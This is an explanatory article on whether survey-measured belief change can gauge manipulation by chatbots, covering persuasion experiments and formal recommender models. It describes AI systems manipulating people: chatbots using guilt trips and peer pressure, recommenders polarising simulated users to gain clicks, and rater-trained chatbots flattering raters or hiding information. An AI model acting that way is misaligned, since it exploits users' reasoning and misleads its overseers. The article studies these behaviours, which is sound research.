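# Belief change as a measure of manipulation in conversations with AI

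## Beliefs, persuasion and manipulation in conversations with chatbots

In research on AI persuasion, belief change is the difference between a person's answers to the same survey question before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. Developers and regulators worry that chatbots are very effective at changing people's minds, and that they do so by manipulation, which many ethicists regard as wrong in itself. These two worries are easy to confuse. Experiments that measure belief change can test the first directly. Whether they can also test the second depends on what manipulation is, and on whether a survey answer is a good proxy for whatever manipulation disturbs in a person.

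### The standard experiment

Most researchers in the field ask people how much they agree with a statement, show them AI-written text or let them talk with an AI system, and then ask again (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on 4,055 people across three experiments. Each participant first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to persuade them by supplying information, a human persuader, or a control conversation with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, each made up of one message from the participant and one reply, and the persuasive conversations typically took about 14 minutes. Participants then rated the same proposal again.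 Several of the same researchers had used this design a year earlier in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025).

The control group is needed because people do not reliably give the same answer twice, even when nobody has argued with them. Some read the question more carefully the second time, and some put the slider in a slightly different place. The control group chats about something harmless, which takes the same time and attention, so its second answers show what people would have answered without the argument. The persuasive effect is the average difference in later answers between the people who had the persuasive conversation and the control group.

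In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), the control group turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side instead of chatting with a chatbot. The comparison therefore shows only how much more a chatbot influences people than one-sided written arguments do.

For example, a participant might rate the statement "the government should provide a universal basic income", meaning a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, at 40 out of 100. If she rates it 55 after a chatbot argues for it over several turns, her belief shift is 15 points.

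She is invented, but the experiment is close to a real one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked American voters about a universal basic income immediately before and after a chat inside a survey. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing position, so a mild opponent like the woman at 40 would have heard the case in favour. The others talked about their impressions of autumn. The researchers measured support by combining three items on five-point scales: whether the federal government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, and whether every citizen should be guaranteed enough to live on.

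Her 15-point change differs from the persuasive effect, which is a comparison between two groups. Suppose both groups start from the same average, the control group's average rises by 2 points, and the average of the group that heard the argument rises by 12. The persuasive effect is then 10 points. Nobody can observe how many of her own 15 points the chatbot caused, because that would also require returning her to 40 and having her talk about autumn instead.

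### Belief, credence, attitude and preference

In this literature, the word "belief" can mean several things. Akbulut and colleagues use it for support for a policy, how a person would split an investment between two funds, and a preference for one food supplement over another. Hackenburg and colleagues use much the same kind of scale but call what it measures attitudes. Four different questions about a basic income show why the choice of word matters.

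| | Question to the participant | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Would most people who received a basic income give up work? | Yes | No |
| Credence | How probable is it that employment would fall within five years? | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Attitude | How far do you agree that the government should provide one? | 40 | 55 |
| Preference | Would you rather have a basic income or the same money spent on child care? | Child care | Child care |

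A belief is what a person takes to be true about a factual claim, and a credence is a belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. A preference ranks options and guides choice.

The 40 in the running example records an attitude. It looks like a credence of 0.4, but the statement contains the word "should", and no later event could show that 40 was too low. The answer to the question about employment, by contrast, could be checked after five years.

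Any of the four answers can change without the others. In the table, the woman has become more favourable to a basic income but would still spend the money on child care. She might also have learned that the policy costs less than she thought and stayed at 40, because cost was not her objection. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between a person's views, which include opinions, beliefs and attitudes, and their preferences, which are the options they favour when there are alternatives. "Belief shift" has nonetheless become a convenient term for a change in any of the four answers, including the woman's attitude.

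### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion broadly as influence that shapes a person's belief or action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion is the kind that gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. They count deception, which plants a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

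Two chatbots might try to persuade the woman in different ways. The first tells her accurately what trials of basic income found about employment, explains what a national scheme would cost, and answers her objection about taxes. The second tells her that almost everyone her age now supports the idea, and that people who still oppose it are to blame for children going hungry. Either chatbot might move her from 40 to 55. The second uses peer pressure and a guilt trip, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists both tactics alongside gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement) and emotional blackmail.

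El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

Researchers also disagree about what else manipulation requires. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort the rival definitions by four features: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it intends to, how unaware the person is of what the system is doing, and whether harm results. Intent and covertness are the most disputed. Under an influential definition from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which Carroll and colleagues quote, a manipulator acts both intentionally and covertly. Klenk offers counterexamples to the covertness condition. Baron accepts a weaker kind of intent,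 in which manipulators need only pursue some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it.

Intent is an awkward concept to apply to a chatbot. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for signs of planning, where the system behaves as though it works out how its words will serve an objective. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) drop the requirement of intent and ask instead whether the human's response benefits the system, judged by its training objective. They acknowledge that this definition may be too broad, since it could include a story that plays on the emotions, or a joke that depends on the listener believing something false until the punchline.

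How to interpret the experiments depends partly on what counts as covert. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people who had the persuasive chat were far more likely than those who talked about autumn to feel that the assistant was trying to persuade them. If manipulation requires a hidden aim, an experiment with an obvious advocate may involve hardly any manipulation. But Carroll and colleagues define covertness as unawareness of *how* a system is trying to change someone, which is a lower bar. The woman can see that the chatbot is trying to win her support without noticing that it is using her guilt to do so.

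### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm comes from the influence itself, when it bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Outcome harm comes from the resulting belief or action. In their example of outcome harm without process harm, an AI system uses rational arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and the person then develops an eating disorder. Process harm can also occur without outcome harm. If the woman moved to 55 out of guilt, she has suffered a process harm even if a basic income would leave her better off.

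They focus on process because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight, so the harm can't be judged from the advice alone. By contrast, Akbulut and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

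Akbulut and colleagues try to measure both process harm and outcome harm. For process harm, they count manipulative cues in the chatbot's replies, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. For outcome harm, they use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy. They acknowledge that this proxy is loose, because a change in belief harms a person only if it goes against that person's interests. A fifteen-point shift towards supporting a basic income, for example, does not show whether the participant was harmed. Researchers cannot test for serious harm directly, because causing it would be unethical.

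### Bounded rationality

Manipulation in this sense depends on exploiting the limits of human reasoning. People reason with limited attention, memory and time, and they rely on shortcuts that usually serve them well but sometimes mislead them in predictable ways. This condition is called bounded rationality.

Loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, is an everyday example. A petrol station that adds a surcharge for paying by card will annoy its customers more than one that takes the same amount off for cash, although the two sets of prices are identical. A chatbot could similarly present the $1,500 a month as something the woman would gain if the policy passed, or as something she loses every month that the government delays. An ideal reasoner would give both versions the same weight, but the woman may respond to them differently even though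 they contain the same facts about the policy.

Using a shortcut, though, is not always a failure of reason. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work by Gigerenzer, who argues that intuition and experience can work better than long analysis in uncertain situations, and they accept that emotion often carries information a sensible person should use. If a conversation counted as manipulative whenever a shortcut played some part, almost any conversation would count, including the honest one about employment and costs.

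Hackenburg and colleagues found that people changed their views more when a conversation contained more checkable claims, and that the total number of claims predicted the change better than the number of accurate ones. They could not determine why. Each claim may add a reason, a larger number of claims may make it more likely that one will suit the listener, or people may take the quantity itself as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, a polite chatbot that makes many factual claims would be persuading people partly through a mental shortcut, even if it never tried to make them feel guilty.

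### Is the shift from 40 to 55 the right quantity?

Some evaluators imply that the answer is yes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of leading AI models, treats a significant opinion shift as the sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation". Under that rule, it doesn't matter which of the two chatbots the woman met.

Akbulut and colleagues do not equate belief change with manipulation. They call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour *persuasive* efficacy because honest and manipulative messages may both have contributed to it. Their results on public policy support this caution. Telling the chatbot to use manipulative cues made such cues much more common in its replies, but made no significant difference to how often participants changed their beliefs. Carroll and colleagues object to using a person's starting point as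 the standard for harm, because people also change without being manipulated, and many changes are for the better, as when the news brings someone's beliefs up to date.

An engineer can apply a definition of manipulation to a working system only if the definition refers to something in the person that the system changes, which formal definitions call a state. People's answers on a scale are the obvious candidate, since researchers already collect thousands of them. But it is unclear whether a change in someone's answer, such as from 40 to 55, is the change that such a definition should refer to.

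For that to be so, the woman's 55 would have to mean roughly what another person's 55 means, and it would have to reflect what she thinks rather than what she supposes the researchers want to read. It would also have to capture enough about her to predict how she responds to the next argument. A shift that disappeared within days, or that made no difference to how she voted, would be weak evidence that a chatbot had taken control of her judgement. Finally, there would have to be a standard to compare the 55 with, such as the number she would have reached if she had weighed the same arguments with unlimited time and no fear of loss. She might then have stopped at 45 or gone on to 80.

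## What formal definitions of manipulation require of a person's state

Researchers first wrote formal definitions of manipulation for recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or products a person sees next. A recommender that earns money from clicks can get more of them by learning what a user likes and showing more of it, or by making the user easier to please. To distinguish the two, a definition has to describe the user as well as the software.

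Most of these definitions start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts repeatedly and learns from the results. It has a set of states S (the possible situations), a set of actions A, a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R, which scores every step. Training searches for the policy that yields the most reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon. "Markov" means that the present state must contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. A number describing a person can therefore serve as that person's state only if no information it leaves out would improve predictions of what happens next.

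### User tampering

Clicks alone fail this condition, as Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) show with an example in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one because they follow politics and the other because they recognised friends in the cover photos. A recommender that records only clicks has identical data about both, but the first student is more likely to open the next article, which is about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for interests that clicks do not reveal, and they let recommendations affect it because what people read can change what interests them.

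This creates a causal path from the system's action, through the user's interests, to the system's later reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can get more reward by changing those interests. The system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect anyone's interests.

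Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system made 30 recommendations per run, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Drawing on studies of social media, the researchers made users more likely to click on their own side's articles after being shown one from the opposing side. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the run working out their leanings. It then recommended mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked, and later collected clicks from the users once they had become more partisan. It exploited tampering with every user except the centrist. An ordinary learning method can evidently find such a strategy where one exists. The simulation doesn't show how easily real readers polarise, because the researchers built that effect into it.

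They also state that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This matters little in their model, where the hidden variable is whatever makes a user click. It matters more when someone wants to replace that variable with a survey answer, because a person can change one of these without changing the others. The woman in the basic-income example, for instance, changed her opinion but not her preference.

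One possible remedy is to estimate a user's interests at the start and reward the system for the clicks that this estimate predicts, so that changing the user doesn't increase its reward. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests. Designers need a way to distinguish the changes a system causes from those that would have happened anyway.

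### Safe shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tries to forecast changes in users' preferences before anyone deploys the system that would cause them. It gives each user an internal state, defined as a sufficient statistic for the user's long-term behaviour, meaning that once you know the state, nothing else about the user helps you predict what they will do. The state includes the user's preferences, which assign a value to every item the system could show.

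Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the researchers infer them from choices. They assume that the more a user values an item, the more likely the user is to pick it from the list on screen. They train a neural network on past lists and choices to find the preferences that best explain what the user picks next. By simulating one choice after another, the network can forecast how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

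The forecast alone does not show whether a shift in preferences is bad. Carroll and colleagues measure how far the forecast departs from a few "safe shifts" that they are prepared to trust, which spares them from defining bad ones. The simplest safe shift is no shift at all, where users keep their initial preferences. Another is the natural shift, which would occur without the system. Ideally, this would be the shift of an "omniscient" user who could find and take in all content. As a rough substitute, they use a user who sees randomly chosen items.

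The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σ E[value of the chosen item now − value of the same item on the safe path],

where the sum runs over all the steps and E stands for the average over chance. If a user clicks on an article that is worth 8 to him now but would have been worth 2 on the safe path, that click adds 6. A large total means that the system pleases mainly the person it has created.

In the simulations, a recommender that planned over many steps scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked only one step ahead. But the items chosen under the long-range planner were worth less by the users' initial preferences (−0.08, against 1.99) and by their natural preferences (−1.09, against 2.01). When the researchers added both safe-shift measures to the training objective, the long-range planner's engagement score fell to 5.28, while its scores rose to 6.21 by initial preferences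 and 4.57 by natural preferences.

The researchers used simulated users because checking the method requires people's true preferences, which no real data set contains. They designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences. They accept that the measure will penalise some harmless systems, such as a recommender that introduces someone to a lifelong love of opera, because their list of safe preference shifts leaves out many good ones.

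### Dynamic rewards and the example of Bob

Three of the same researchers later generalised the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) as ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are the situations and actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T now gives the joint probability of the next situation and cognitive state. R_θ is a separate reward function for each cognitive state, so a person can score the same event differently after their cognitive state changes.

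In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories puts him in an "influenced" state at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. In his natural state, Bob gives doing nothing 10 points and conspiracy theories −100. Once influenced, he gives doing nothing −100 and conspiracy theories 100. Suppose he starts in his natural state and the system acts three times.

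| Whose scores count | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Natural Bob throughout | −300 | 30 |
| Influenced Bob throughout | 300 | −300 |

The top row shows real-time reward. Over H steps, influence yields −100 + 100(H − 1) and doing nothing yields 10H, so influence yields more whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to this sum, because each click they count reflects the user's preferences at the time he clicks. Such a system would always turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he strongly objects at first.

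No single policy is best by both Bobs' scores. The researchers compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count, and every one of them goes wrong in some setting:

- Using Bob's initial scores protects him if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and would pull him back even if he happened to change his mind.
- Using his final scores rewards the system for changing him even if it acts only once.
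- Using the scores he would have had without the system leaves natural Bob alone, but gives up on helping anyone to improve beyond their natural drift, as a good tutor might.
- The most cautious rule accepts only policies that every version of Bob considers at least as good as the system doing nothing. In his case, that leaves doing nothing.

In a companion example, Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired but approves of it once she has some energy. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. The two cases are mathematically identical, so the difference must come from a judgement the formalism does not contain about which state of the person to trust.

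The sums in the table also assume that a point means the same thing to both Bobs, which the researchers neither assert nor deny. If natural Bob knew how the system added the scores, he could protect himself by exaggerating his dislike of conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob could then exaggerate in the other direction, and each would keep exaggerating more to outdo the other, without end.

DR-MDPs define a policy as influencing a person if it changes the probabilities of their future cognitive states from what they would have been had the system done nothing. This definition covers both good and bad influence.

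Beliefs don't fit easily into the scheme, because Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function had changed when the person had only learned a fact about the world. They suggest modelling beliefs separately and scoring events as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that a system could not gain by deceiving anyone. But current methods for learning what people want from their feedback mix beliefs with moods, biases and preferences, so in practice θ has to include all of them. In their 2023 survey of definitions, Carroll and colleagues note that an AI system may not separate beliefs from the rest internally either.

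### Delicate state

Designers might avoid choosing between the two Bobs by giving the system no incentive to change Bob. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a state "delicate" if it is hard to specify what the system should aim to make it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They suggest political beliefs as an example. Few people would trust a technology company to write a reward function for the correct political beliefs, and it might be unethical to try.

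Their method splits the state into a delicate part and a robust part. Training calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action. If the default is to do nothing, the calculation leaves out Bob's conversion, so the system loses 100 points for every conspiracy theory and gains no reward by changing him.

The system may still change people's beliefs as a side effect of pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that accidental pressure on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but survives any amount of fumbling. They suppose that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions, but they know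 of no way to prove that any system is stable. Their method also depends on causal effects that experiments cannot identify beyond a single step, so a designer has to assume a causal model of the user.

Chatbots raise a further difficulty because some of them, such as AI tutors, are meant to change people's beliefs. A training method that gave no credit for effects that pass through a student's beliefs would barely reward a tutor for teaching.

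### Gains from exploiting bounded rationality

Bob's example doesn't specify how the conspiracy theories influence him. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) examines the mechanism more closely. A recommender that gets more clicks may have understood its users better, or it may have exploited the flaws in their reasoning more effectively.

To test whether a recommender gains clicks by predicting users' preferences well or by manipulating users, the researchers first show simulated users each item on its own and record how likely each user is to click on it. Neighbouring items and earlier recommendations can't influence these initial preferences, and the top-scoring items are the user's favourites. The recommender then arranges items into lists. If it predicts preferences well, the extra clicks should go to users' favourites. If total clicks rise while the favourites'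 share of them falls, the researchers treat this as a sign of manipulation.

One experiment uses the decoy effect. A traveller can choose between a fast, expensive journey, which is her favourite, and a slow, cheap one. The recommender adds a third journey that is slower and costs more than the cheap one. Hardly anyone wants this decoy, but it makes the cheap journey look better. Listing the cheap journey and the decoy at the top gets more clicks in total, but fewer clicks on the traveller's favourite.

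In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a model to simulate people's clicks on search results for 35,000 queries. Lists in order of initial preference got clicks on 19.6% of items, and 83.8% of those clicks went to favourites. The researchers then tried every possible order of each list and kept the one with the most clicks. The click rate rose to 23.2%, but the favourites' share of clicks fell to 55.0%. SetRank, a ranking algorithm that accounts for how the items on a list affect one another, came in between, with a click rate of 20.3% and a favourites' share of 72.9%.

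Zhu and colleagues count a system as manipulative if a user's preferences change during the interaction and the platform earns more as a result, whether or not anyone intended it. That would include a bookshop website that shows a reader an accurate review, after which she prefers the book and buys it. The definition is broader than their experiments because it doesn't require bounded rationality, which the researchers built into the simulated users by making their choices sensitive to decoys. They also assume that behaviour reflects preferences at the time, so a traveller who falls for the decoy really does prefer the slow journey while she is looking at the list.

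### A buyer who reasons almost perfectly

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) presents an economic model in which an online platform offers a buyer one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good or bad. The buyer starts with some degree of belief that it is good and updates this belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Only bad products produce bad news, and they all do eventually, but some of them are "glossy", meaning that an attractive appearance or a drawback that appears later hides the bad news for a while.

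AI gives the platform an information advantage, because the platform can use data about similar customers to tell which products start out glossy. The buyer knows that glossy products exist and allows for them. Her only mistake is not realising that the platform can recognise them, so she learns nothing from its choice to offer her this product rather than another.

Suppose a buyer's credence that a product is good is 0.5, and that half of all bad products are glossy but no good ones are. If the product is glossy, the platform knows it is bad. Otherwise, the platform's credence that it is good rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. The buyer pays 0.5 in both cases, because the platform always charges what she thinks the product is worth. Her credence rises as long as no bad news arrives, and the price rises with it.

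If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform does better by steering her away from glossy products, and she benefits from its knowledge. If the gloss lasts, the platform will sometimes offer her a glossy product ahead of one she thinks more highly of, and the AI leaves her worse off than before. The harm grows with the number of products, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), the published version of the model by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, has the same three results.

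A fully rational buyer would ask why the platform was offering her this product. In one simple equilibrium that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, she treats any offer other than the product she rates highest as a sign of manipulation, so the platform can't use what it knows. All the harm in the model therefore comes from the buyer's failure to ask this question, which an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would ask.

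### The general form of the definition

None of these papers offers a definition that covers all the others. The idea that Zhu and colleagues and Acemoglu and colleagues share can be reconstructed as follows: a system manipulates a person when it gains from a change in the person that an ideal reasoner with the same information would not have undergone.

In symbols, let θ₀ be the person's state before the system acts and θ₁ the state afterwards. Let θ_ideal be the state that an ideal reasoner would have reached from θ₀ with the same information, and let V(θ) be the reward that the system can expect from a person in state θ. The system manipulates the person if

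θ₁ ≠ θ_ideal and V(θ₁) > V(θ_ideal).

Acemoglu's buyer fits this closely. The other papers replace θ_ideal with something more practical, such as the preferences of someone with a random feed, a user's response to an item shown alone, or the state that would have followed a default action. These substitutes describe what would have happened without the system, or without part of its influence, but a person can also reason badly without the system. Someone who learns from a chatbot that her medicine is dangerous now believes something very different from what she would have believed otherwise, but it may be exactly what an ideal reasoner would believe.

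The ideal reasoner in this definition is usually a Bayesian, who revises every credence exactly as probability theory requires, but probability theory does little to determine what such a reasoner would come to like or want. The definition also ignores people's preferences about their own preferences, which DR-MDPs cannot express directly either.

### From recommendations to conversations

In a conversation, each message from the chatbot is an action, and the transcript so far is part of the situation S. The woman's state θ includes her attitude to a basic income, her beliefs about employment, her mood, and her trust in the chatbot. T describes how each message changes all of this.

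What the chatbot gains depends on its training. Developers commonly train chatbots on the judgements of people who compare finished answers. Carroll and colleagues point out that this resembles using Bob's final scores, since the raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Without precautions, such training can reward a chatbot for flattering the raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

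Nobody can observe θ, but researchers can ask about it. A survey answer is a noisy observation of the person's state:

answer = h(θ) + noise,

where h is the way that person turns a state of mind into a position on the slider. When the woman goes from 40 to 55, the 15 points combine a change in h(θ) with the difference between two lots of noise. Averaging over many people removes most of the noise, provided that it is as likely to push answers up as down. The control group's conversation corresponds to the system doing nothing.

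The persuasive effect is therefore an estimate of only the average influence, in the DR-MDP sense, on one part of θ. If a chatbot moved half the participants up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the persuasive effect would be zero, even though the chatbot had influenced everybody. Estimating manipulation, rather than just influence, also requires specifying θ_ideal.

### Six requirements

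The buyer's belief in Acemoglu's model works perfectly as a state because the economists designed it to. Her credence is a probability that the platform can calculate exactly. Together with her estimate of how likely a bad product is to be glossy, it sums up everything relevant in her past. It lasts until new evidence arrives, it determines what she will pay, and she can be compared with a fully rational buyer. Researchers who move a real person's answer on a slider from 40 to 55 can't assume that the belief they measure has any of these properties. Measured belief can serve as the state in the reconstructed definition if it meets six requirements.

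| Requirement | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Common scale | If the same number stands for different states in different people, or in one person at different times, researchers cannot pool answers to estimate the transition function T. |
| Truthful report | If people misstate what they think, the link between the answer and θ breaks, and an answer can change while θ stays the same. |
| Sufficiency | If something outside the measure affects how the person responds to the next message, the measure violates the Markov condition and T cannot predict from it. |
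| Persistence | If the change fades before the system's next chance to benefit, the influenced state drops out of the sum of future rewards. |
| Bearing on choice | If the person acts the same way at 55 as at 40, V(θ) is the same in both states and the system has gained nothing. |
| Standard of comparison | If nobody can say where good reasoning would have led, θ_ideal is undefined and the definition cannot separate manipulation from any other influence. |

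How strict each requirement is depends on what the system stands to gain. A decoy has to work only while the list is on the screen, and a misleading headline has succeeded once someone clicks on it, so it hardly matters in either case whether the effect lasts. It matters a great deal if the aim is to win the woman's vote in an election three months away.

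## Agreement scales before and after a conversation

Agreement scales only partly meet the first requirement, that the same number always describes the same state. They allow fair comparisons between randomly assigned groups, which is how persuasion researchers use them. They are much less reliable for measuring how much any one person's belief has changed, and a definition of manipulation based on a person's state also needs that measurement.

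### The signed shift and the persuasive effect

When a chatbot argues against each person's existing view, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, success means a higher rating from opponents and a lower one from supporters. Giving each shift a sign puts both on the same footing:

signed shift = (after − before) × s,

where s is +1 if the persuader argues for the statement and −1 if the persuader argues against it. The woman who went from 40 to 55 after hearing the case for a basic income has a signed shift of 15. A supporter who hears the case against it and drops from 70 to 62 has a signed shift of (62 − 70) × (−1) = 8. Their ratings rose by only 3.5 points on average, but they moved an average of 11.5 points towards the side they heard.

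Now suppose an experiment recruits people sceptical of a basic income. Average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among those who hear the argument and from 40 to 43 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 52 − 43 = 9 points, three fewer than the average signed shift of 12 points among those who heard the argument.

Some of those three points may be drift, perhaps because a favourable news story came out that week or because people warmed to the idea after thinking about it for a survey. The rest may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be followed by answers closer to the average. Suppose the population average is 50, and three quarters of the variance in first answers comes from lasting differences between people and one quarter from momentary noise. People who first answer 20 will then average 50 + 0.75 × (20 − 50) = 27.5 the second time, because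 some of them were unusually sceptical when they first answered.

Regression to the mean matters most when a chatbot argues against whatever people said first. Low answers tend to rise and high answers tend to fall, both in the direction the chatbot argues for. A study without a control group could therefore report a sizeable signed shift for a chatbot that persuaded nobody. A control group removes this error, provided that researchers count each member's shift as positive when it is in the direction the chatbot would have argued for, and negative otherwise.

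Researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression that includes the first answer as a covariate, a variable whose influence they want to allow for:

after = a + b × before + e × treated + error.

"Treated" is 1 for people who heard the argument and 0 for the control group, so e is the persuasive effect. If chance had put the treated group's starting average at 42 instead of 40, and b were 0.8, the regression would subtract 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points from the nine-point gap and estimate an effect of 7.4. Including the first answer also makes the estimate more precise. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8 within each group, it removes 64% of the variance in the second, so researchers need only about a third as many participants for the same precision.

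The control group can't remove effects that only a persuasive conversation has. Such a conversation can change how someone reads the question. The woman may begin by picturing a small monthly payment and then learn from the chatbot that the proposal is for $1,500. Her 40 and her 55 would then be ratings of two different policies. A persuasive chat may also make people want to please the researchers in a way that a chat about autumn does not.

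People who leave before the second rating can also bias the comparison if more of them leave one group than the other. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after random assignment, and there were some signs that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers repeated their analyses assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held.

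### Immediate effects in two large projects

The *Levers* project, later published in *Science*, consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated a political issue on three items before and after the conversation, and explained their ratings in writing. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points across the conditions and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the chatbot's position at the start. The researchers also used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, its instructions and its training. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed.

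Every participant used the same response format, and random assignment gave each chatbot a similar mix of people, so differences in how people use the slider should roughly cancel out between conditions. This makes comparisons between chatbots credible. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for a version from August 2024. Instructions to give facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for instructions to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o.

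In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a similar design to compare AI with increasingly skilled people. The full project covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, including those in a separate experiment on charitable donations. The three attitude experiments covered ten policy proposals, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

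| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
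| AI | Instructions to lead with information | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, but the AI was still more persuasive. Its figure in the table is the average from the first two experiments. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

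People could take part up to five times, on a different issue each time, so the regression behind these figures adds terms to the basic formula. These adjust for the issue, the number of conversations the participant has already had, and the average tendencies of each persuader and each participant. The participant term corrects for people who rate every proposal generously, but not for people who use only the middle of the slider. A ten-point shift from one of them may represent a much bigger change of mind than ten points from someone who uses the whole range.

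Dropout rates were slightly higher in the three attitude experiments, at 4.3% to 5.0%. In the first two, people were more likely to drop out of the human conditions than the AI and control conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the most and least favourable results possible given these dropouts, and the AI changed attitudes more than the humans did across that whole range.

### Equal distances on the slider

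Averaging shifts treats the agreement scale as an interval scale, on which ten points is the same amount of change everywhere. But going from 50 to 60 may mean that someone has started to lean one way, while going from 85 to 95 may mean that a committed supporter has given up a last reservation. It could also mean that she pushed the slider further to show that she enjoyed the chat.

| Measure of the change | From 50 to 60 | From 85 to 95 |
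|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the remaining distance to 100 | 20% | 67% |
| Increase in the odds, if the ratings were probabilities | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |

All three measures are arithmetically sound, but they give different answers about which person changed more. There are good mathematical reasons to prefer the odds for a probability. But an attitude to a basic income isn't a probability, and researchers can't tell from the survey question which measure to use.

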